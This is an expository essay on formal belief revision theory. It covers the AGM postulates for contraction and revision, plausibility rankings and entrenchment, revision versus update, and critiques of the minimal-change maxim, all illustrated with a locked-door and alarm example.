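# Belief revision without a concept of knowledge: belief sets, update rules and AI alignment

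## Describing an agent by its beliefs alone

Belief revision theory, a field of both philosophical logic and computer science, studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. Its standard version is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

Suppose an agent believes that the front door is locked and the alarm is on, then learns that the door is open. It should give up its belief about the lock, but whether it should still believe that the alarm is on depends on how the alarm works. If the alarm has nothing to do with the door, the agent should probably keep believing that it is on. If the alarm arms itself only when the door is locked, the agent should perhaps conclude that it is off, or have no view. Belief revision theory deals with questions of this kind, and the answers don't depend on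 whether the agent ever *knew* that the door was locked. Leaving out knowledge is unusual in philosophy, where it has been a central subject since Plato.

### Sentences, worlds and belief sets

The theory represents beliefs by sentences of a formal language. Write p for "the door is locked" and q for "the alarm is on". Connectives build further sentences from these, such as ¬p ("the door is not locked"), p & q ("both are true") and p ∨ q ("at least one is true"). A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences A if it is true in every case where all the sentences in A are true. Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives three conditions on Cn. Everything in A is also in Cn(A); enlarging A never removes anything from Cn(A); and drawing consequences a second time adds nothing new, so Cn(Cn(A))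 = Cn(A).

A belief set K is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it, written K = Cn(K). The agent in the example has the belief set Cn({p, q}), which contains p, q, p & q, p ∨ q and, less obviously, "the door is locked if and only if the alarm is on". In *Approaching the Truth via Belief Change in Propositional Languages*, Cevolani and Calandra say that an agent accepts a sentence if K contains it, rejects it if K contains its negation, and suspends judgment if K contains neither. The agent in the example suspends judgment on whether it is raining.

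A belief set can also be represented by possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could be, in which every sentence of the language is either true or false. Two basic sentences allow four worlds, and n of them allow 2ⁿ. A belief set corresponds to the worlds in which everything in it is true, so fewer worlds remain open as an agent believes more. Of the four worlds, believing only p leaves two, and believing both p and q leaves one. Niiniluoto, in *Belief Revision and Truthlikeness*, identifies a world with a maximally consistent set of sentences, which is a consistent set that would become contradictory if any further sentence were added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls it the received view that people believe propositions, understood as sets of worlds.

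The agent fully believes everything in K, which means it treats those matters as settled. Full belief differs from credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as 0.9 that the alarm is on. Isaac Levi, a Columbia University philosopher whose work shaped the field, rejected Gärdenfors's suggestion that full belief is just credence 1. For Levi, to believe a claim fully is to stop counting its falsity as a serious possibility, one to consider in inquiry or in deciding what to do. On this usage, someone who said "I fully believe that the door is locked, but it might not be" would be incoherent. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, Levi (1999) gives the example of a coin tossed until it first lands heads. The probability that the tossing will stop after finitely many throws is 1, yet it might never stop, so an agent can have credence 1 that it will stop without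 fully believing it.

### Three ways to change a belief set

Expansion, K+p, adds p and its consequences and removes nothing, so K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K÷p, removes p without adding its negation. Revision, K\*p, adds p and gives up whatever beliefs must go to keep the result consistent. In terms of possible worlds, expansion rules out those where p is false, and contraction readmits some that the agent had ruled out. When p contradicts K, revision moves the agent to worlds it had ruled out.

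Because the door is open, the agent needs to revise its beliefs by ¬p. Expansion would leave it believing both p and ¬p, and therefore everything, since every sentence follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Contraction by p would leave it with no view about the lock, although it has just learned that the door is open. Revision avoids both problems, but it has more than one possible outcome. The agent might end with Cn({¬p, q}), in which the alarm is still on. It might keep its old belief that the door is locked if and only if the alarm is on, and end with Cn({¬p, ¬q}). Or it might suspend judgment about the alarm and end with Cn({¬p}).

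All three are consistent, and each contains the new information. The old belief set included both "the alarm is on" and "the door is locked if and only if the alarm is on". Either one is compatible with an unlocked door, but the two together are not, and logic does not determine which to give up. Cevolani and Calandra note that the AGM postulates do not determine this either. The result depends on how much importance the agent attaches to each belief, which theorists represent by an ordering called entrenchment.

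### Logical omniscience and Levi's reply

A belief set contains all its own consequences, so the agent it describes is logically omniscient, meaning that it believes everything its beliefs imply, which no person does. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* gives the standard example of the absurdity for knowledge, that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, would know every theorem that follows from them. The same problem arises for belief, since a mathematician can accept the axioms for a whole career without forming any opinion on most of their consequences.

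One defence of closed belief sets is that they make the logic much simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers this defence but concedes that the idealisation is unrealistic. Levi goes further and reinterprets a belief set as what an agent is committed to believe, which is more than the agent actually believes. Suppose Jones believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. He is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if the thought has not occurred to him. When it does, his commitments stay the same, but his performance, the extent to which he lives up to them, improves. Poor memory, limited powers of calculation and emotional upset can all keep an agent from fully living up to its commitments.

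The reply works, but only by turning the theory into a standard against which to measure a thinker. Levi compares states of full commitment to the equilibrium states of classical thermodynamics, since the theory specifies which equilibrium an agent should move to after a change but not the psychological path there. He therefore expects such models to predict behaviour badly, and remarks that Gärdenfors tended to give them more of an explanatory role. Predicting whether Jones will invite Sue's father-in-law to a party requires knowing what Jones has worked out, and the belief set does not contain that information.

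### What knowledge would add

Most philosophers hold that knowing something takes more than believing it. The belief must be true, and the believer must have good grounds for it, since a lucky guess does not count as knowledge. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two short cases in which a belief meets both conditions and still seems to fall short of knowledge. In a similar case, the agent judges whether the door is locked from an indicator light that has worked for years but jammed last night on green, the signal for "locked". If the door happens to be locked, the agent's belief is true and it has good reason for it, but it is right only by luck. Epistemologists have since looked for a further condition to exclude such luck, for instance that a reliable process must have produced the belief. None of their analyses has won wide acceptance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia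 of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, and some epistemologists doubt that knowledge can be analysed at all. A theory of belief change that started from a definition of knowledge would inherit this dispute.

### Why Gärdenfors and Levi left it out

That may be a practical advantage of the omission, but the main argument for it came from Gärdenfors's *Knowledge in Flux* (1988), the first monograph on AGM. In a passage that Cevolani and Calandra quote, he wrote that truth and falsity are "irrelevant for the analysis of belief systems". They concern the relation between beliefs and the external world, which he held was not needed to analyze how beliefs change. He expected traditional epistemologists to find this heretical, and wanted to show how many of their problems he could treat without mentioning truth.

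Niiniluoto reconstructs the reasoning behind the claim. Gärdenfors accepted that a rational belief system largely mirrors an outside reality. He then separated this "objective" side from the internal relations among beliefs, and observed that, for the agent itself, there is no difference between knowing something and fully believing it. The agent at the open door needs a theory of revision because it cannot tell which of its old beliefs are false and discard only those.

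This is a good argument about what a revision rule can take as input, but truth can still be relevant to judging the rule, because an observer who knows the facts can ask whether agents that follow it end up with more true beliefs or fewer. Some of the complaints were about terminology. Niiniluoto warned against the common habit in artificial intelligence of using "knowledge" and "belief" as equivalents. Hans Rott, a logician who has himself contributed much to the theory, pointed to the title of Gärdenfors's book, *Knowledge in Flux*. In a review of the book, Rott (1989) had already described its subject as representations of knowledge, "or better" of beliefs. Later, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, he wrote that the book takes no account at all of whether our alleged knowledge is true, and found it irritating that the usual models leave out the correspondence of beliefs with the real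 world.

Levi also left knowledge out of the description of the agent, but he kept truth. Olsson's *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* traces Levi's starting point to the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. Descartes had recommended doubting whatever one coherently could. Peirce answered that real doubt needs a positive reason, usually a surprise, and that the mere logical possibility of error is not such a reason. Levi concluded that an agent does not need to justify what it already fully believes, all of which is true from its own standpoint, but does need to justify changing those beliefs.

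Levi's own example, which Olsson retells, is the invasion of Iraq. George W. Bush and his advisers presumably had no doubt beforehand that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction. On Levi's view, they did not have to justify that belief to themselves, although they arguably had to justify it to the public and to the United Nations. One can, however, ask for their reasons for giving the belief up afterwards, because that was a change. Levi used the name "pedigree epistemology" for theories concerned with how somebody acquired a belief, and he wanted epistemologists to attend to "the improvement of knowledge rather than its pedigree".

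An agent that is certain that everything in K is true seems to have no reason to remove anything from it. Suppose the agent aims to arrive eventually at the complete truth, which it believes includes everything in K. If it removes a sentence, it risks never getting it back, or even ending up with its negation. It should therefore only ever add beliefs, and so could never correct a mistake. Levi avoids this conclusion by restricting the concern with error to the next step of inquiry. A contraction cannot introduce a false belief at that step, because it introduces no beliefs. It loses information, but the loss can be worthwhile if the smaller set of beliefs is a better starting point for building a more informative theory. So an agent can be certain of what it believes now and still grant that it may have reason to change its mind later. Expansion, by contrast, may introduce a false belief,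 and Levi holds that the information gained must be valuable enough to justify that risk. He objects that Gärdenfors shows no such concern with avoiding error.

Olsson accepts this only in part. He argues that it is reasonable to care where a belief came from once we consider the social side of knowledge. In the door example, the agent may have no reason to ask where its own belief came from, but a neighbour deciding whether to rely on the agent's word has good reason to ask.

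Suppose one agent has pushed the bolt home by hand and another has read the jammed light, and both have the belief set Cn({p, q}). Given the same input, a given revision rule assigns them the same new belief set, and it would do so even if p and q were both false. The belief set doesn't record whether a belief is true, what its grounds are or how reliable its source was. The formal theory has only a state, an input and a rule, which is a function that assigns a new belief set to each pair of a belief set and an input sentence. Time does not appear explicitly. Cevolani and Calandra phrase the inputs as orders, "Add A to your belief set!" or "Remove A from your belief set!", which include no evidence.

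### Databases, legal codes and the 1985 paper

The omission looks less strange given the field's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces belief revision to two traditions that met in the 1980s. In computer science, programmers had always needed procedures for updating databases, and in 1983 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi introduced the idea that some entries have priority over others. In philosophy, Levi posed many of the field's main problems in the 1970s and supplied much of its formal framework. William Harper's 1977 work was also influential. Gärdenfors came to the subject by studying conditional sentences, which have the form "if p, then q".

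Alchourrón and Makinson came to belief revision from law, through papers in 1981 and 1982 on changes in legal codes. When a legislature repeals a norm that also follows from other norms in the code, it must repeal some of those as well, and there may be several ways to choose them. This problem has the same structure as that of the door and the alarm, although a legal code is not a body of knowledge. A database also needs an update procedure, whether or not its entries are correct.

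One of the theory's ancestors did keep track of justification. The truth maintenance systems that Jon Doyle developed in 1979, also called reason maintenance systems, stored the reasons for a program's beliefs so that the program could withdraw a belief once it lost its support. Rott's review presented Gärdenfors's theory as a real alternative to these "justification theories", describing it as a coherence theory, which deals with how beliefs fit together rather than what justifies each one. A decade later, Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, still described truth maintenance and AGM as two separate literatures and proposed to continue investigating both.

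## The AGM rules for adding and removing beliefs

Before Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson worked together, Gärdenfors had proposed general rules, called postulates, that a reasonable change of belief should obey. Alchourrón and Makinson had studied a procedure for removing a sentence from a theory, which keeps a largest possible part of the theory that no longer implies the sentence. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson 1985) generalized this procedure and proved that the general version produces exactly the changes that Gärdenfors's basic postulates allow. AGM can therefore be used as a list of rules or as a procedure, and later writers have added other procedures that fit the same rules.

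### Giving up a belief

Contraction is the easier place to start, because it brings in no new information. In the rules, p and q stand for any sentences. Cn(∅), the set of consequences of the empty set, contains only logical truths, such as "the door is locked or it isn't". A ⊆ B means that B contains everything in A, and p ↔ q means "p if and only if q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives six basic postulates:

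| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K÷p | The agent stops believing p, unless p is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | The agent gains no beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K÷p = K | If the agent did not believe p anyway, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K÷p = K÷q | Giving up either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result. |
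| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | Adding p back restores every belief that the agent lost. |

If the agent believes p, only Recovery limits how much else it may lose when it gives up p. Suppose the agent at the door has to stop believing that the door is locked. It could drop every belief except the logical truths without breaking any of the first five rules. But if it then added "the door is locked" again, it would regain only that sentence and its consequences, not its belief about the alarm, which violates Recovery. Recovery is the most disputed of the six rules because it sometimes requires the agent to regain beliefs without good reason.

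### Coming to believe something new

The six basic postulates for revision look similar:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K\*p = Cn(K\*p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K\*p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K\*p ⊆ K+p | The agent gains only what follows from its old beliefs together with p. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K\*p = K+p | If p is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent just adds it. |
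| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K\*p | Only a contradictory input can make the agent's beliefs contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K\*p = K\*q | Logically equivalent inputs have the same result. |

Success is the controversial one here, since it leaves the agent no way to refuse an input.

These rules fully determine the new belief set when the input is compatible with K, but constrain it very little otherwise. In the open-door example, the input ¬p contradicts K, so Vacuity does not apply. Inclusion is trivial, because K+¬p is contradictory and contains every sentence. The agent may therefore adopt any consistent belief set that contains ¬p, even one in which it has forgotten everything else, as long as equivalent inputs produce the same set.

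Revision and contraction are closely connected. The Levi identity defines the first in terms of the second:

K\*p = (K÷¬p)+p

To revise by p, the agent gives up ¬p and then adds p. Contraction is the hard step, as Huber (2014) observes in *Belief Revision I*, because it turns an input that conflicts with K into one that the agent can simply add. It must come first because adding p to a set that contains ¬p would produce a contradictory set, in which nothing distinguishes the agent's earlier beliefs from their negations.

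The Harper identity, named after William Harper, conversely defines contraction in terms of revision: K÷p = K ∩ (K\*¬p), where ∩ means the elements that two sets share. An agent that gives up p keeps the old beliefs it would still hold if it learned that p is false.

### Ranking the worlds

The belief set alone doesn't determine what the agent should believe at the open door. The missing element could be a plausibility order, which ranks possible worlds from most to least plausible. Huber gives four conditions for such an order. Any two worlds are comparable, though they may tie. If one world is at least as plausible as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as plausible as the third. The most plausible worlds are exactly those compatible with K. Every non-empty set of worlds has a most plausible member. Logicians call a ranking that meets the first two conditions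 a total preorder.

With p for "the door is locked" and q for "the alarm is on", the agent might rank the four worlds like this:

| World | Door | Alarm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| pq | locked | on | 0 |
| ¬pq | unlocked | on | 1 |
| p¬q | locked | off | 2 |
| ¬p¬q | unlocked | off | 3 |

Rank 0 is the most plausible. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 0, 5, 6 and 90 would work just as well. An agent with this ranking believes p and q, and finds it more plausible that it is wrong about the lock than about the alarm.

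To revise by a sentence, the agent moves to the most plausible worlds in which the sentence is true. The door is unlocked in ¬pq and ¬p¬q. Since ¬pq is more plausible, K\*¬p = Cn({¬p, q}), and the agent still believes that the alarm is on. To contract by a sentence, the agent keeps the worlds that fit its current beliefs and adds the most plausible worlds in which the sentence is false. Contracting by p therefore gives the worlds pq and ¬pq. The alarm is on in both, but the door is locked in only one, so K÷p = Cn({q}).

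This example satisfies several of the postulates. The revised set contains ¬p, as Success requires, and is consistent, since a world is still possible. Adding p to Cn({q}) gives back Cn({p, q}), as Recovery requires. Adding ¬p to Cn({q}) instead gives the revised set Cn({¬p, q}), in line with the Levi identity. The Harper identity also holds, since the sentences in both Cn({p, q}) and Cn({¬p, q}) are the consequences of q.

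If the alarm arms itself only when the door is locked, the agent should instead rank ¬p¬q at 1 and ¬pq at 3. It will then conclude that the alarm is off when it finds the door unlocked. If it ranks the two worlds equally, it will suspend judgment about the alarm. Logic alone allowed three outcomes, and each corresponds to a different way of ranking the worlds in which the door is unlocked.

Adam Grove introduced this way of modelling revision in 1988, using concentric spheres of worlds. The innermost sphere contains the worlds that K leaves open, and each larger sphere adds less plausible ones until the outermost contains every world. In the example, the first sphere contains only pq and the second adds ¬pq. To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains at least one world where p is true and keeps only the p-worlds in it. Grove requires that such a smallest sphere exist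 for every consistent sentence, since otherwise there might be ever closer p-worlds and no closest ones.

Grove adapted the spheres from the philosopher David Lewis, who had used them to analyse counterfactuals, sentences about what would have happened if things had been different. Huber points out that Lewis puts only the actual world at the centre, whereas Grove's centre contains every world the agent's beliefs leave open. If those beliefs are false, the actual world lies further out. This difference matters for a theory without knowledge because Grove's model measures distance from what the agent believes, without requiring us to identify the actual world.

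### Keeping different changes in line

The ranking also makes the agent's responses to different inputs fit together, which the six basic postulates do not. For example, an agent might believe that the door is locked and that the alarm is on. If it learns that the door is unlocked, it still believes that the alarm is on. If it learns that the alarm is off, it still believes that the door is locked. But if it learns that at least one of its two beliefs is wrong, it concludes that both are. Each response is consistent and accepts the input, and the agent satisfies all six basic postulates. Yet it is odd for the agent to find a double error the most likely explanation of "at least one is wrong" when it expects a single error in each of the other cases.

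AGM's supplementary postulates, which concern conjunctions, exclude this sort of behaviour:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive overlap | (K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p & q) | A belief that survives giving up p, and also survives giving up q, survives giving up "p and q". |
| Conjunctive inclusion | If p ∉ K÷(p & q), then K÷(p & q) ⊆ K÷p | If giving up "p and q" costs the agent its belief in p, it loses at least what it would have lost by giving up p alone. |
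| Superexpansion | K\*(p & q) ⊆ (K\*p)+q | Whatever the agent believes on learning "p and q", it also believes if it revises by p and then adds q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K\*p, then (K\*p)+q ⊆ K\*(p & q) | The converse holds if q is compatible with the result of revising by p. |

The last two rules amount to a single idea. If q is compatible with what the agent believes after learning p, then learning p and then q has the same result as learning both together. This is roughly how Friedman and Halpern put it in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*.

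The erratic agent violates Superexpansion. "At least one belief is wrong, and the door is unlocked" is logically equivalent to "the door is unlocked", so the agent must believe that the alarm is on after learning the longer sentence, just as it does after learning the shorter one. But if it first learns that at least one belief is wrong, and then adds that the door is unlocked, it believes that the alarm is off. An agent with a ranking cannot do this, because if ¬pq is more plausible than ¬p¬q when the agent learns that the door is unlocked, ¬pq is still more plausible when the agent learns only that at least one belief is wrong.

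With the original ranking, an agent that learns that at least one of its beliefs is wrong moves to ¬pq, just as it would if it learned that the door is unlocked. Rott showed that this pattern is general. Given the six basic rules, the two supplementary rules for revision hold exactly when revising by "p or q" always gives the result of revising by p, the result of revising by q, or the beliefs common to both.

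The contraction rules work the same way. When the agent is asked to give up "the door is locked and the alarm is on", it readmits ¬pq, the most plausible world where the conjunction is false. It therefore stops believing that the door is locked but still believes that the alarm is on, just as it would if asked to give up p alone.

### Remainders and selection functions

The 1985 paper worked directly on sets of sentences, without ranking worlds. It started from remainders. A remainder is a largest part of the belief set K that does not imply p, the sentence the agent has to give up. "Largest" means that putting back any of the missing sentences would make the set imply p again. The set of all remainders is written K⊥p.

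The example is small enough to do by hand. If logically equivalent sentences count as one, the agent's belief set contains eight: p & q, p, q, p ∨ q, p ↔ q, "if p then q", "if q then p", and the logical truths, which all count as a single sentence. To stop believing p, the agent must drop p itself and p & q, which implies it. It cannot keep all of the other six, because q and p ↔ q together imply p, and so do p ∨ q and "if q then p". The best it can do is one of these two:

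- Cn({q}), which contains q, p ∨ q, "if p then q" and the logical truths
- Cn({p ↔ q}), which contains p ↔ q, both conditionals and the logical truths

A selection function γ picks the remainders that the agent considers most worth keeping, and it must pick at least one if any exist. If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders, because every belief set implies p, and the function returns K unchanged. The contracted set contains the beliefs common to all the selected remainders: K÷p = ⋂γ(K⊥p). This is partial meet contraction, and combining it with the Levi identity gives partial meet revision.

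If the agent picks only Cn({q}), it gets the same result as it did with the ranking. If it picks both remainders, it keeps only what they share, which is "if the door is locked, the alarm is on" and the logical truths. When it then learns that the door is unlocked, it has no view about whether the alarm is on.

The two extreme policies both go wrong. Maxichoice contraction always selects exactly one remainder, in order to lose as little as possible. When it removes p, it readmits exactly one world where p is false. An agent that uses it in revision by ¬p is therefore left with a single open world, and has an opinion about everything. If the agent at the door had no idea whether it was raining, a maxichoice revision of its belief about the lock would also give it a belief about the rain.

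Full meet contraction always selects every remainder, so it readmits every world where p is false. After revision by ¬p, all of those worlds are open, so the agent believes only that the door is unlocked and whatever follows from that. It no longer believes that the alarm is on, or that Paris is in France. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both policies as technically useful but highly unrealistic, and partial meet contraction was designed to allow choices in between.

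### Entrenchment

Ranking worlds or remainders is convenient for proofs, but people more naturally compare individual beliefs. Gärdenfors suggested that an agent should first give up the beliefs that have the least explanatory power and informational value. He represented this by an entrenchment ordering, in which p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q that it is less entrenched. The ordering has five conditions:

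- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q. An agent cannot give up q and keep p, so it should not be readier to lose q.
- Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ (p & q) or q ≤ (p & q). To give up a conjunction, the agent has to give up at least one part, so the conjunction is at least as entrenched as its weaker part.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ordering.
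- Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

A plausibility order determines an entrenchment ordering. The less plausible the most plausible world in which a belief is false, the more entrenched the belief. In the example, the most plausible world in which p is false is ¬pq, which has rank 1, and the most plausible world in which q is false is p¬q, which has rank 2. The belief about the lock, p, is therefore less entrenched than q. "At least one of p and q is true" is more entrenched than either, because it is false only at rank 3.

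When the agent gives up p by contraction, it keeps another belief r just in case p < (p ∨ r) or p is a logical truth. Comparing p with p ∨ r tests whether r would still hold if p were false. The agent keeps q, since p ∨ q is more entrenched than p. It drops p ↔ q, since p ∨ (p ↔ q) is equivalent to "if q then p", which fails at rank 1, as p does. The result is again Cn({q}). Huber gives a simpler formula for revision. To revise by p, the agent keeps every sentence more entrenched than ¬p, adds p, and takes all the consequences.

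In Huber's example, Sophia believes that it will be sunny on Wednesday, that it will rain on Tuesday and that weather forecasts are always reliable. Her belief about Wednesday is the least entrenched and her belief about forecasts the most. When she learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days, she has to give up either her belief about forecasts or her belief about Wednesday. She gives up the belief about Wednesday because it is less entrenched, and she keeps her belief about Tuesday because the forecast doesn't conflict with it.

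It is less clear which beliefs should be more entrenched than others. Gärdenfors thought that an agent should generally keep laws of nature in preference to single facts, because laws explain more. *Belief Revision in a Nutshell* (Testa 2024) repeats an example of his in which someone believes that all European swans are white, that Sweden is in Europe, and that the bird in the trap is a swan from Sweden. The bird turns out to be black. Testa thinks it clearly more reasonable to give up the generalisation about swans than the location of Sweden. That is probably right, but it means giving up a generalisation to keep a single fact, so explanatory power is only one of the things that make a belief hard to give up.

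Evidence can also influence the theory through entrenchment. The agent that pushed the bolt home may hold its belief about the lock more firmly than the one that read the jammed light. If both learn that one of their two beliefs is wrong, the first may doubt its belief about the alarm, while the second may doubt its belief about the lock. But the entrenchment ordering, like the belief set, does not record why an agent holds a belief or whether it should.

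### What the representation theorems prove

A representation theorem shows that the operations satisfying a set of postulates are exactly those that a given construction produces. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that an operation of contraction satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if some selection function generates it as a partial meet contraction. They proved that it also satisfies the two supplementary postulates if and only if some such function always chooses the best remainders according to a transitive preference relation. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that entrenchment orderings generate exactly the operations that satisfy all eight postulates, and Grove proved the same for systems of spheres, so remainders, entrenchment and spheres all describe the same class of agents.

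The easy half of each theorem is checking that the construction satisfies the rules. The harder half is starting with an operation known only by its results and finding a selection function or a ranking that produces them. Testa sketches how this works for partial meet revision. The function selects every remainder of K by p that contains all the old beliefs that survive revision by ¬p. In the door example, the surviving beliefs are Cn({q}), and only one of the two remainders contains them, so the function selects that one. One can recover a ranking of worlds in a similar way, by asking which of two worlds the agent would choose if it learned that one of them was actual. Economists use similar reasoning to infer a consumer's preferences from purchases.

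The theorems are useful because they show exactly how much freedom the postulates leave. Anyone who accepts all eight accepts that a rational agent's revisions follow a ranking, and can choose only which ranking. *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (2025) notes that the ranking carries the same information as the agent's conditional beliefs, meaning what it would believe on learning any given thing. Researchers can also start from an ordering and study the revisions it produces. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) does this with orderings other than the total preorder.

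The theorems do not show that the postulates are correct. Recovery holds for every partial meet contraction of a belief set, so someone who finds Recovery implausible can take that as an objection to partial meet contraction. The theorems also do not show that an agent has a ranking stored anywhere. Friedman and Halpern write only that it behaves "as though" it had one. And since the ranking that keeps the alarm on and the one that turns it off both satisfy all eight postulates, the theorems do not determine which is better, even where the facts about the alarm make one of them a bad guide.

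In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of how to build systems that revise beliefs, Almeida and Casals (2026) identify a practical obstacle to using AGM. AGM requires an ordering or a selection function but gives little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. They add that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, so no known algorithm is fast on every input. The ordering also applies to only one belief set, and AGM does not supply a new one for the next input.

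### When the world itself has changed

Suppose an agent believes that a door is locked and then learns that it is open. The agent might have been wrong, or someone might have unlocked the door since. AGM was made for the first case. Friedman and Halpern trace this to the theory's origins in the philosophy of science, where it is reasonable to assume that the laws of physics stay the same while a scientist experiments.

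The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that recording a change in the world needs a different operation from revision, called update. Their example is the database command "increase Joe's salary by 5%", which replaces a salary that was correct until the raise.

Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2014) retell a well-known example in *Compositional Belief Update*. An agent believes that either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both, and does not know which. Someone then orders a robot to put the book on the floor. Afterwards the agent should believe that the book is on the floor, but should have no view about whether the magazine is, because the magazine may have been there already and putting the book down would not have moved it.

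AGM revision gives a different answer. "The book is on the floor" is compatible with what the agent believed, so by Vacuity the agent just adds it and concludes that the magazine is not on the floor. This would be right if the agent had looked into the room and seen the book, because it would have learned which of the two objects was there all along. But it is wrong after the robot's action, because putting down a book does not remove a magazine.

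In *Dynamics of Beliefs*, Konieczny describes revision as selection and update as transition. Revision considers the agent's open worlds together and selects the most plausible ones that fit the input. Update takes each open world separately, moves it to the nearest world where the input is true, and collects the results. In the example, update leaves the world with only the book on the floor unchanged and turns the world with only the magazine on the floor into a world with both there. Konieczny shows that applying any AGM revision operation to each world separately yields an update operation.

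The two operations can therefore agree when only one world is open. The agent that believes p and q has only the world pq to move, and if it uses the same ranking for both operations, it gets Cn({¬p, q}) whether it was mistaken about the lock or someone has just opened it. If an agent's beliefs are already contradictory, revision by a consistent sentence makes them consistent again, but update cannot, because the agent has no open worlds to move.

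Some later work makes the contrast between revision and update look smaller. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, finds that six of the eight revision axioms also hold for update. Update has only weaker versions of the other two, Subexpansion and the part of Vacuity that preserves old beliefs when the input is compatible with them. The book example violates the full version of Vacuity because the agent stops believing that exactly one object is on the floor. Bonanno also agrees with an earlier result that, for a fixed belief set, revising is "much the same as updating".

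Friedman and Halpern dispute the usual distinction between revision and update. They argue that revision requires the truth values of sentences, rather than the world itself, to stay fixed, and that this is possible in a changing world if the sentences carry dates. "The door was locked at noon" does not become false when somebody opens the door at one o'clock. They show that if every sentence is dated in this way, update comes very close to satisfying the AGM rules, and falls short only because its prior ranking of possible histories may leave some of them incomparable. On this view, much of the difference between revision and update lies in the language used to describe the situation.

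They also point out that revision and update both treat the input as a bare sentence, and assume that the agent learns nothing from an observation beyond what the sentence states. Agents usually learn more than that from real observations. For example, a trekker in Nepal who finds out that it is raining in Boston may also learn that there is cable television in Nepal.

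## What minimal change means and whether the rules require it

Minimal change is the maxim that a revision should disturb earlier beliefs no more than the new information requires. The maxim is hard to make precise, and the AGM postulates enforce it much less than most descriptions of the theory suggest. Explanations of AGM usually say that the theory rests on minimal change, and Almeida and Casals still present it as one of the central ideas. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) states it as keeping the new belief state as close as possible to the old one.

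### Rott's two dogmas

Rott finds two versions of the maxim in the literature. Under one, an agent should change as few of its beliefs as possible, and under the other, it should give up its least entrenched beliefs. He calls both dogmas because the field's leading authors, himself included, kept repeating them while building theories that do not conform to them.

To change as few beliefs as possible, an agent needs a way to compare the possible outcomes of a revision. The obvious way is to look at the sentences on which each outcome differs from the old belief set K, meaning those that are in the outcome or in K but not in both. An outcome K2 is closer to K than K1 is if K1 differs from K on every sentence that K2 does, and on others too. Rott proves that when the new information contradicts K, this comparison never ranks one outcome as closer than another.

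Call the new information a, and suppose that K is consistent and contains ¬a. Let K1 and K2 be different belief sets that are consistent and contain a. One of them must contain a sentence that the other lacks, so say that x is in K2 but not in K1. Now consider two sentences:

- "If a, then x" is in K, because it follows from ¬a, and in K2, because it follows from x. It is not in K1, which contains a and would then have to contain x. Only K1 disagrees with K here.
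- "a and x" is in K2. It is not in K, which contains ¬a, or in K1, which lacks x. Only K2 disagrees with K here.

Neither outcome is closer to K than the other. When the agent at the door learns that it is unlocked, Cn({¬p, q}) keeps the belief that the alarm is on, which Cn({¬p}) loses. But Cn({¬p, q}) also adds "the door is unlocked and the alarm is on", which the agent did not believe before and which Cn({¬p}) leaves out. Counting the sentences on which each outcome differs from K doesn't separate them in this example either. If equivalent sentences count as one, the language has sixteen, and Cn({¬p, q}), Cn({¬p, ¬q}) and Cn({¬p}) each differ from K on exactly eight.

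Every outcome is therefore minimal by this measure, even one that keeps nothing but the new information. If a cautious agent believes only what all the minimal outcomes have in common, it is left with just the new information and its consequences.

Entrenchment looks more promising, since it lets the agent weigh its beliefs. Yet an AGM agent sometimes drops the more entrenched of two conflicting beliefs and keeps the other. Rott's example, transferred to the door, uses this ranking:

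| World | Door | Alarm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| pq | locked | on | 0 |
| p¬q | locked | off | 1 |
| ¬pq | unlocked | on | 2 |
| ¬p¬q | unlocked | off | 3 |

The agent believes that the alarm is on, and that if the alarm is on, the door is locked. Together these imply that the door is locked, so the agent must give up at least one of them when it learns that the door is unlocked. The belief about the alarm is less entrenched, because it is false at rank 1, while the conditional is false only at rank 2. But the most plausible world with an unlocked door is ¬pq, where the alarm is on, so the agent keeps the less entrenched belief and gives up the conditional.

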